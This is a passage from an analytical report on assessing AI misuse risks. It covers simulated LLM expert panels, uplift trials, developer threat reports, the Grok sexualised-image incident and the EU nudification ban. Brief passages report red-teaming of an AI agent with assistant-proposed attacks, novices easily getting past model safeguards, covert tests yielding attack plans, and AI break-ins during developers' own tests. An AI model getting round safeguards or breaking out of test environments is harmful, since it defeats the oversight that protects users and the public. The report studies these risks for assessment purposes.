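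The professionals mentioned uses of AI 94 times and the citizens 66 times. Twelve professionals wrote about AI that manages a law firm's cases, which no citizen mentioned. But the two groups mentioned risks almost equally often, 51 times for professionals and 50 for citizens. The largest difference in risk mentions was between professionals in the EU, who made 30, and those in the United States, who made 21.

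Professionals more often mentioned lost jobs and damaged reputations, while citizens, especially in the EU, wrote more about losing human contact and trusting AI too much. In one professional's story, an AI system summarises an asylum seeker's account and understates what happened to her. A paralegal trusts the summary, and the authorities refuse the claim. The story already has an actor, a path and a harm, so an assessor could use it as a risk scenario with little extra work.

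With 25 people in each group, such counts can suggest differences but not establish them. The study also defined a legal professional as anyone who reported working in the legal sector or in a legal role, so that group may have included office staff as well as lawyers. The results still support asking both groups, because lawyers alone would probably have thought less about lost human contact and citizens alone would have missed case management.

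### Whether more ideas meant better coverage

The AHA! figures allow a rough check on how much a longer list still misses, using a method with which biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two independent catches contain A and B fish, with C in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ A × B / C

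For the loan system, the workers found 9.0 types of harm per affected group and GPT-3 found 10.3. Together they found 13.7, so about 5.6 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 16.6, which suggests that the two sources together missed about three types. The true total is probably higher, because the lists were not independent. People and language models tend to list the same obvious harms, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

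None of these trials measured whether the extra harms later occurred. A test like the one at the blood-thinning clinic would have to use incidents that happened after the language model's training, since the model might otherwise reproduce an incident from its training data instead of predicting it.

AI suggestions can also narrow people's thinking. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people tried to make an AI agent misbehave, some with an assistant that proposed attacks. The proposals helped those who did not know where to start, but six participants said the proposals had anchored their thinking. In *Privy* (2025), users of a tool for finding privacy risks had the same worry, and one deliberately wrote down ideas before looking at the tool's. Participants in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues also preferred to think first, and one noticed that people became less critical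 of the AI when time was short.

It therefore seems best for assessors to write their own lists before they see any suggestions, much as experts in the IDEA protocol give their estimates before they meet. There is fairly good evidence that AI help produces longer lists, but only weak evidence that it helps people find the harms that matter most.

### Language models as a panel of experts

Once assessors have a scenario, they need estimates, but panels of human experts are slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with language models. Five copies of a model each play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They answer in rounds, as in any Delphi study, and another copy summarises the answers between rounds.

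The researchers began with questions that have known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the scores of other agents. For the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing an average. Most of this accuracy depended on knowing which agents were involved. When the researchers removed all names and descriptions, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three sets of tasks.

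The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The range that a simulated expert considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

In the December 2025 cyber study by Murray and colleagues, the simulated panel's probabilities for ransomware attacks on small companies were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI systems.

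When Lorenz and Fritz repeated that exercise with other models, they again found close agreement on probabilities and less agreement on the number of attackers and attempts. But this time the simulated experts' figures were not consistently lower. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates of how much AI would increase these quantities were higher than the human experts' estimates, while GPT-5.1's were closer to them. An assessor therefore can't correct a simulated panel by raising all its quantities by a fixed amount.

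One disagreement came from a misunderstanding of the question about ransom payments. The question was meant to be about the size of a payment when a victim does pay, but it gave two baseline figures, a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

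Simulated panels make this kind of correction easier, because busy people don't have to meet again. But the researchers noticed the problem partly because they had human answers for comparison. An assessor who used only the simulated panel might have accepted the lower figure.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

If a simulated panel agrees with human experts, it has reproduced their judgement, which may be wrong. Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal group with a given AI system would successfully write a certain type of malware. The human and simulated experts also started from the same baseline figures, and the models had probably learned from many of the reports that human specialists read, so their estimates can easily be close together and still be far from the truth.

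Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with two human panels from an earlier study of malware. The human panels' estimates differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel, so it must have been at least 11.6 points away from the other. How accurate the simulation looks therefore depends on which experts the researchers recruited.

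The accurate predictions of test scores are better evidence, because those answers can be checked. But they show only that a model can use the scores of similar AI agents to estimate how well another agent solves puzzles. No comparable data exist for estimating how many criminals would take up ransomware.

A further objection is that this uses AI to judge AI. If language models generally underestimate how much they help attackers, each simulated expert would make the same mistake, and averaging their answers would not remove it. A developer that used its own model to estimate the danger from its next one would risk shared blind spots, as Anthropic did when Claude reviewed its misalignment assessment. The developer would also have an interest in a low figure. The objection applies even if the model has no motive of its own.

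In the ransomware exercise, the simulated experts' answers varied more between models than between specialist roles. In the first round, answers from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while answers from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points. After the simulated experts had seen each other's reasons, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4 points. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. Using models from several developers should help, though these models may have learned from much of the same text.

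In the December 2025 study, one expert looked for implausible values in the simulated estimates for the other eight scenarios. Such a review can catch absurd numbers, but an estimate that is 70% too low may look reasonable if nobody knows the right one.

Simulated panels are more useful for finding ambiguous questions and for updating estimates when new evidence appears. Lorenz and Fritz also simulated a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Giving GPT-5.1 observations published after that study lowered its median estimates by 11% to 28%. Updating the human experts' estimates in the same way would have required another panel.

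### Uplift trials

Uplift trials directly measure AI's effect on people by giving the same task, which represents one step of a misuse scenario, to participants with and without AI. Evidence from such trials would have been valuable in 2025, when several companies released models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

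*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer. The problems were "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can serve medicine or cause harm. Access to language models improved the novices' performance, and the improvement seems to have come more from correcting mistakes than from gathering information or working out explanations.

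The participants also relied heavily on the models, and their answers often contained text that a model had written, though they didn't accept everything it suggested. The trial therefore measured partly what the novices could do with help and partly what the models could do alone. This distinction may not matter for a task done entirely on a computer, because an attacker needs only the result. It matters a lot for laboratory work, where someone has to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something has gone wrong, so good results at a computer are weak evidence of success in a laboratory.

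The vast majority of participants with AI access reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This gives some support to the assumption in Murray and colleagues' cyber models that users can get past safeguards without difficulty. But the participants were volunteers working on set problems, and a company that watches for suspicious accounts might notice a person who asked similar questions for months.

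The auditing experiment provides a comparison from security because its participants attacked an AI agent. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports that attacks based on the assistant's proposals succeeded 19.1% of the time (34 of 178), more than three times the rate for people working without the assistant, which was less than 6%. Attacks that people with the assistant wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time.

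The participants were auditors with limited time, using an assistant built for the purpose, so the result doesn't show that AI makes hackers three times as successful. An experienced criminal might gain less from the suggestions, or might use them far better. The result applies to one kind of attack on one kind of target, and would need to be measured again as the assistants and the agents improve.

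### Putting a measured ratio into a risk model

A risk model can use such a result in place of an expert's guess. If the model already has a baseline for the step that the trial tested, then:

chance with AI ≈ baseline chance × (success rate with AI / success rate without AI)

In the earlier malware study, the baseline was a 25% chance that attackers without AI would develop the malware. For attackers with an AI system that could solve the hardest test task, the human and simulated panels' average estimates ranged from 38% to 82%.

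Suppose a trial tests this step on 200 people, and 20 of the 100 without AI succeed, compared with 36 of the 100 with AI. The ratio is 1.8, so the new estimate is 0.25 × 1.8, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 2.9, which puts the estimate between 28% and 72%. That range is as wide as the gap between the panels. A trial with four times as many people and the same success rates would narrow it to between 36% and 57%. Small trials can therefore replace a guess with a measurement without making the estimate much more precise.

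Multiplying a high baseline by a ratio can give a chance above 100%. For example, a baseline of 60% and a ratio of 1.8 give 108%. Modellers can avoid this by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the hypothetical trial, AI raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.5625, a factor of 2.25. Applied to a baseline of 60%, that factor gives a chance of 77%. If nobody succeeds without AI, neither method works, and modellers have to use the success rate with AI directly.

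The measured ratio replaces only part of the expected-harm formula:

| Factor | What an uplift trial can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Almost nothing | How many people want to cause this harm, and how many more would try if it became easier |
| Attempts per actor | How much time AI saves on the tested step | Whether attackers would use that time for more attempts |
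| Probability of success | The change in success on the tested step | The other steps, and how closely volunteers resemble real attackers |
| Harm per success | Sometimes the quality of the result | How many people it would harm, and how quickly defenders would respond |

Everyone in a trial has already agreed to attempt the task, so assessors still have to guess the number of actors, and that guess can change the result more than the measured ratio does. Two assessors could accept the ratio of 1.8, leave the attempts per actor and the harm per success unchanged, and still reach very different estimates. One who thinks that easier malware would attract 10% more attackers would conclude that AI roughly doubles the expected harm, while one who thinks it would attract five times as many would conclude that AI increases the harm ninefold.

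## Observed use and the harms assessors missed

Records of what people do with released AI systems give a rough idea of how many try to misuse them, which uplift trials can't measure. They also let assessors compare their chosen scenarios with the harms that occurred. The main records are studies of chatbot conversations, developers' reports on accounts they banned, and collections of incidents reported in the press.

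### What people ask chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) covers use of OpenAI's chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Software sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic, so the researchers did not have to read the messages. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, according to the HBS AI Institute, one of whose associates co-wrote the study.

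Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to carry out a task, and 11% were mainly self-expression.

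Judging by these figures, the office worker's question about notice periods seems typical and a request for help with a pathogen very unusual. Developers select risks mainly by magnitude, so they may still be right to concentrate on weapons. But the growth in personal use is a good reason to write more scenarios about people at home, who often have no colleague to check an answer.

An assessor can learn little about harm from the topic of a conversation. The fraudster's polite account notice would be in the writing category, along with many genuine notices. The study also can't show what people did with the answers. An assessor could use it to estimate how many managers ask a chatbot legal questions, but would need other evidence to find out how many fired someone because of a wrong answer.

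### Threat reports from developers

OpenAI regularly reports on people it has caught misusing its models. It said in the October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The abuses it looks for include scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns. It repeatedly found that these networks had added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

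Romance scams are a good example because they are much older than AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some of their prompts to ChatGPT by hand and used an automated chatbot to draw in their targets.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. An assessor who wrote a separate scenario for each scheme and estimated the number of actors in each would count this group four times.

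Much of what these groups ask for looks like office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT to format data for spreadsheets and polish their work reports.

Google and Anthropic also publish threat reports. OpenAI welcomed them in the June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and acknowledged that its own view is partial. OpenAI's February edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives one reason this matters. An operation may use different companies' models at different stages, so each company might see only a part of the crime that looks harmless on its own.

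### Incidents from the press

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the cases with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with a manual keyword search. Two researchers reviewed each report to identify the tactics and, where possible, the goal. The models have changed a great deal since then, but the study is still a useful record of what the public knew by early 2024.

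In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited what the AI system could do rather than attacking the system itself. Most cases required little technical skill. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%). In one fraud, an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of several colleagues.

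The researchers recorded non-consensual intimate imagery of adults 24 times and child sexual abuse material 10 times. These counts can include the same case more than once, because a case could involve several tactics or media. In a separate count of tactics by goal, cyberattacks accounted for only 3 of the 249 entries. An assessor who selected scenarios by their prevalence in this dataset would have ranked sexual imagery well above cyberattacks.

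The study's definition of misuse excludes accidents and malfunctions without a "discernible actor", so it would cover the fraudster but not the lonely teenager or the office worker. Because cases like the last two are excluded, the results can't be used to judge how common those harms are.

Incident databases collect reports continuously. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that publishes AI-generated summaries of news stories. Two of its entries concern sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports about 3 million images. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), which is about criticism from former employees, reports over a million. The two entries largely describe the same incident, so adding their figures would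 probably count many images twice, and counting entries would overstate the number of incidents.

### What the records leave out

A developer's threat report includes only the misuse that the company detected and chose to publish. A company that hires more investigators may report more misuse even if its users behave no worse, and one that publishes nothing may appear to have none. If OpenAI had caught half of the networks that misused its models, 40 reported networks would imply 80 in total, but if it had caught one in 20, they would imply 800. Nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer, and the company may not know either.

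Detection can also depend on luck and outside help. OpenAI started investigating the Cambodian group after WhatsApp gave it a lead. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer has no account for a developer to ban, so this kind of misuse is especially easy to miss.

Collections of press reports have a different bias. Marchal and colleagues warn that journalists may pay less attention to harms that are hard to notice, and that covert operations may go unreported. For example, newspapers are much less likely to report on an abusive partner who reads a victim's conversations than on a fake video of a politician, and the victim may have good reasons not to want the abuse reported.

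Even a complete list of cases in which people used AI would not show how much harm the AI added. Without it, the fake dating agency might have found just as many victims using human writers, or it might have closed because it could not afford them. These reports provide some evidence about the number of actors in the expected-harm formula, but much less about attempts, success or losses.

Covert tests can reveal possible misuse that nobody has yet recorded. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four widely used AI platforms on two conventional scenarios chosen in discussions with experts: a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and a physical attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) found that all four produced information that someone could use in an attack, a judgement GAO checked partly by interviewing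 experts.

### Judging foresight after the event

When a harm occurs that was missing from a developer's list, the developer may never have thought of it, may have ranked it low, or may have recognised the danger and failed to act. These failures need different remedies. A better search method might find an overlooked scenario, but it would not help a company whose managers had read about the scenario and released the product anyway.

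Harms that assessors foresaw and prevented leave no record, which makes it easy to judge past assessors too harshly. Suppose assessors foresee 20 harms and act on all of them. Their safeguards stop 15, but the other five happen anyway, along with five that nobody foresaw. An incident database would contain ten harms, half of them unforeseen, even though the assessors had foreseen 20 of the 25.

Biological weapons are an example of this difficulty. If no AI-assisted epidemic has followed the release of models with extra safeguards in 2025, the safeguards may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. We can't tell which explanation is right from the absence of an epidemic.

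Old warnings can be misleading too, because after almost any disaster someone can find an earlier article that predicted it. To judge whether a company should have listened, an assessor would also have to count the equally confident warnings about things that never happened. A warning is stronger evidence if it described a specific path to harm, or if the harm had already begun on a small scale.

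### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the company said at launch that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress.

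In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week (150,000 per 100 million) and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These signs don't prove that the users were worse off, and the company warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

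Rare behaviour is hard to count accurately. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are heavily attached to a chatbot, and a detector catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag about 2,350 people, 57% of whom are heavily attached. If it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 11,300 people, only 12% of whom are heavily attached. Counting everyone flagged would put the rate at 0.23% in the first case and 1.1% in the second, although the true rate is 0.15%.

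OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to its standard tests for future models. More than 170 clinicians supported the work, for example by writing model answers or rating the chatbot's responses. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 50% of the time, and the updated version 97%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

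A similar test before the launch would probably have revealed the weakness. But OpenAI drew on real use to define the problem, so it is less certain that anyone could have written such a good test before seeing how real conversations went wrong. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. The test measures only what the chatbot writes, so a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to see friends passes even if the teenager doesn't go.

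NIST had foreseen this harm more than a year earlier, when it included emotional entanglement in its July 2024 list of generative AI risks, and OpenAI had already done research on emotional reliance. The company seems to have foreseen the harm too but given it a lower priority than suicide, although the lack of a good test may also explain some of the delay.

Starting with suicide made sense because it is more severe and easier to recognise. But in the teenager's scenario, nightly conversations and growing isolation come well before any mention of despair. A test that covers only the final crisis misses the period when help might be easiest to give. OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to recognise risk that emerges gradually, so its safeguards now fit that scenario better.

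### Sexualised images made with Grok

Users of the social network X can ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and the account posts the result publicly. On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) updated its safety framework, which concentrated on malicious use and loss of control. The tests it named covered hazardous biology and chemistry, hacking, honesty and sycophancy (excessive flattery). One condition for releasing a model was that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. None of the named tests measured whether Grok would undress a real person in a photo.

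Grok's image feature had appeared the day before, according to Holyrood. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest surged on 31 December, when xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Many users had asked it to remove clothes from photos of women and children.

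Several groups tried to count the sexualised images. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to identify them and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group, estimated the total from a random sample. AI Forensics also analysed users' requests in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for a day, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot gives the share of images that Oh considered sexualised.

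| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
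| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour, or 85% of Grok's images |

The results differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and swimwear, for example, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and describe their estimate as conservative. CCDH's criteria concern what an image shows and do not mention consent. The OECD entry that gives the same figure still describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although some users may have altered photos of themselves.

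CCDH found 101 sexualised images that were likely to show children. According to The Decoder, CCDH scaled this up to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about 23,000 of them were of this kind. Sampling error alone would put the figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could widen that range considerably. But even the lowest estimates are enough to establish that the harm was real and very large.

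On 8 January, X restricted image generation through the account to paying users. About a week later, it announced that the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Those limits did not initially apply to Grok's separate app and website. Regulators in the EU, Britain and Ireland opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

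There is strong evidence that this harm was foreseeable. Marchal and colleagues had already described paid "undressing" services and AI-generated nudes of high school students. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that people had been using Grok's account to make sexual deepfakes since summer 2025. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, more than thirty organisations had written to the White House about Grok's safety months before the surge.

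The letter alone would be weak evidence, because old warnings are hard to judge. The earlier misuse of the same account is much stronger evidence, particularly because xAI promised in its framework to monitor public interactions with Grok and respond rapidly to risks. The published record therefore best fits a harm that the company could see and did not do enough to prevent. It doesn't show who inside xAI had assessed the danger, or whether someone had ranked it low. Outsiders had little information because, according to Fortune (2025), xAI had released Grok 4 that July without publishing any safety tests.

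The scale may have been harder to predict. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok put a similar ability inside a large social network, where anyone could use it with a short public request. An assessor who looked only at what image models could do might have seen little change and missed how easily people could now use them and how far the results would spread.

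xAI (2026) replaced the framework in June. The new version's four main risk areas are the ones that the EU's Code of Practice specifies. Sexual images are not among them, although the framework allows xAI to add other risks and mentions harm to fundamental rights. PC Gamer reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed Spicy Mode as a risk in the documents for its share offering. Investors thus received a warning about a feature that had no heading of its own in the safety framework.

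### The European ban on "nudification"

The changes to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both added one in March 2026. The timing suggests that the Grok images influenced lawmakers, but "nudification" apps had been in the news for more than two years by then, so lawmakers had also been slow to act on a visible harm.

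The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans systems intended to make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems built for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general-purpose image generator can therefore be banned because of misuse its provider never wanted.

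Providers must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so records of real use have a legal role. A provider that learns of a new way to undress people in photos must respond, even if its original risk assessment omitted the problem.

The ban on non-consensual material is narrower than the public complaints about Grok. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and leaves out partly nude images that show neither. An altered photo of a woman in an ordinary bikini would probably be lawful under this rule, although CCDH would have counted it. Using the 3 million figure to estimate how much harm the ban could prevent would therefore give too high a number.

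The EU's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that researchers found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online that afternoon. Together, the ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. Violations can lead to fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, but the October figures provide a baseline for measuring whether visits fall.

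### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Assessors anticipated hacking, which appears in several developers' frameworks and in the EU's Code. For this risk, the records can show whether assessors were right about how soon AI would help attackers and how much damage would follow.

Cyberattacks were rare in the press cases from 2023 and early 2024. That could mean few hackers used AI, or that successful hackers rarely told journalists about their tools. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that criminals and groups associated with governments were using it. Assessors were right to list hacking before there was much evidence of it, and a strict rule of listing only harms that had already been common might have led them to leave it out.

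Their estimates of timing are harder to check, because a capability threshold doesn't include a prediction of when a model will reach it. xAI's two frameworks allow a limited comparison. In December 2025, the company cited outside tests in which models had to find and combine many security flaws. Its models remained "below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional", so xAI relied on training and instructing them to refuse harmful requests. Six months later, it wrote that advanced models could already give "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing attacks and planning operations. By then, it also used filters and monitoring against cyber misuse.

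The models had probably improved in those six months, but the two statements are also about different things. A model can be worse than a professional hacker and still help an amateur through a difficult step or save a professional several hours. So even if the test correctly showed that the models fell short of a professional, that was a weak reason to think refusals would be enough. A developer that had written separate scenarios for an amateur and a professional might have noticed this sooner.

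The scale of the harm is still uncertain. OpenAI's reports on scam networks are consistent with the increase in amateur fraud that Murray and colleagues estimated with their models, but they can't confirm its size because a list of banned accounts contains almost none of the data needed. Researchers would have to know how many attacks took place, how many succeeded and what they cost, and then estimate how many would have succeeded without AI.

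The forecasts that the EU's Code requires may soon allow better tests of timing, because someone can later compare the predicted dates with what happened. But a forecast about a model's abilities will not show when criminals will start using those abilities. Some may adopt a new model within days, while others may keep a method that already makes money.

Assessors also seem to have been less prepared for attacks that nobody intended, such as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests in the summer of 2026. Developers had already considered that an AI system might escape control, but at the end of June xAI still called exact scenarios of this kind "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". An assessor who treated hacking only as misuse would have written scenarios about criminals and spies, and missed these break-ins.

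## Why experts disagree and what narrows the differences

Incident records are too incomplete to settle most disagreements about AI misuse. Chemical engineers have studied a similar problem by having several teams analyse the risks of the same plant, so the differences between the teams' results came mainly from their methods and assumptions.

### Several teams, one chemical plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the first of these exercises, the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazards Analysis, from 1988 to 1990. Eleven teams from several countries analysed the same ammonia plant. The teams' results differed by up to a factor of 100,000, according to *Case Studies Illustrate the Benefits of Simulation Modeling* (Maggi, Verna and Stevens). *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the organisers could not analyse the sources of this spread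 in enough detail.

The follow-up project, also called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and aimed to find those sources. Its seven teams came from a regulator, a company, a university and several research institutes. They analysed a storage site with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated ammonia tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams could visit the site and received the same documents and the same answers to their questions. Each team searched for hazards with its own methods, then estimated how often accidents would happen and how far the gas would spread, both for its own scenarios and for a common list of 11.

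*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) shows that the results still differed widely. The five teams with comparable results estimated how far from the site a permanent resident's annual chance of dying in an accident falls to 1 in 100,000. Their answers ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the estimated number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. A planner who wanted to keep homes out of the lethal zone around a burst pressurised tank would have kept them 570 metres away using one team's figures and 3,800 metres away using another's.

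The teams agreed much more closely on rankings. All six teams that estimated probabilities ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. The seventh team counted how many safety barriers would have to fail, without considering how strong each one was, and ranked the same accident among the most likely. Rankings may therefore stay similar when probability estimates differ widely, but not when teams use different methods.

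### Different scenarios or different calculations

Lauridsen and colleagues did not calculate how much of the spread each cause produced, but they rated the causes by importance. The definition of the scenarios rated highest, with five stars. Failure rates for some equipment and the choice of gas model got four, differences between computer codes got three, and the initial search for hazards got two.

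The search for possible accidents was rated a minor source of disagreement because every team had found the most important ones. That may not be true for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out in their paper on open problems that engineers in fields such as nuclear power can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but assessors of general-purpose AI can't. Two teams assessing the same AI system could therefore easily miss different dangers.

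The refrigerated tank shows why definitions mattered so much. The common list included its "catastrophic rupture", which some teams took to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. The teams' estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

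In other cases the teams disagreed because they lacked knowledge. When a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and their estimates of the lethal distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Nobody understood the process well enough, so a better definition would not have helped much.

The project then tested how much of the disagreement about frequencies would disappear if the teams used common assumptions. For the 10-inch pipe, for example, they had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and some had assumed constant use while another assumed only 20 hours a year. The coordinators set common values for such details, and six teams recalculated the frequencies.

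| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break at the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Break at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The median ratio for the 11 accidents fell from about 150 to 44. Almost all the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe had come from unstated details. But the ratio grew for three accidents, including the truck's tank, where one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. Much of the remaining spread came from failure rates, because teams used different databases and sometimes took different numbers from the same one.

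### When expertise is reliable

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the expert to predict outcomes from what they can observe, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess masters meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters usually meet neither. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when these conditions aren't met.

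Some judgements about AI misuse meet these conditions much better than others:

| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this attack get past this defence? | Fairly, until one side changes its methods | Yes, often within hours |
| Will this laboratory procedure work? | Mostly | Yes, usually within days or weeks |
| How many criminals will adopt a new AI model? | Only weakly, because models and prices keep changing | Slow and incomplete |
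| How likely is an AI-assisted epidemic? | Unknown, because there are no past cases | None |

A virologist may be very good at judging whether a novice would notice a contaminated culture, but no better than anyone else at guessing how many novices want to start an epidemic. Rapid progress in AI also makes experience less useful, because a security analyst whose knowledge of AI capabilities comes from last year's models may be wrong about this year's.

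These conditions apply to intuition, so an expert who doesn't meet them can still produce a useful estimate from data or explicit reasoning. But it may be impossible to check that estimate. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, consider it virtually impossible to validate estimates of rare, severe accidents by experiment. As a partial substitute, they describe collecting 20 or 30 years of industry-wide data on more common warning signs, such as alarms, small leaks and emergency shutdowns, and using it to estimate how often a disaster will follow. AI companies could record blocked misuse attempts and near misses in the same way, although data from older models may be a poor guide to new ones.

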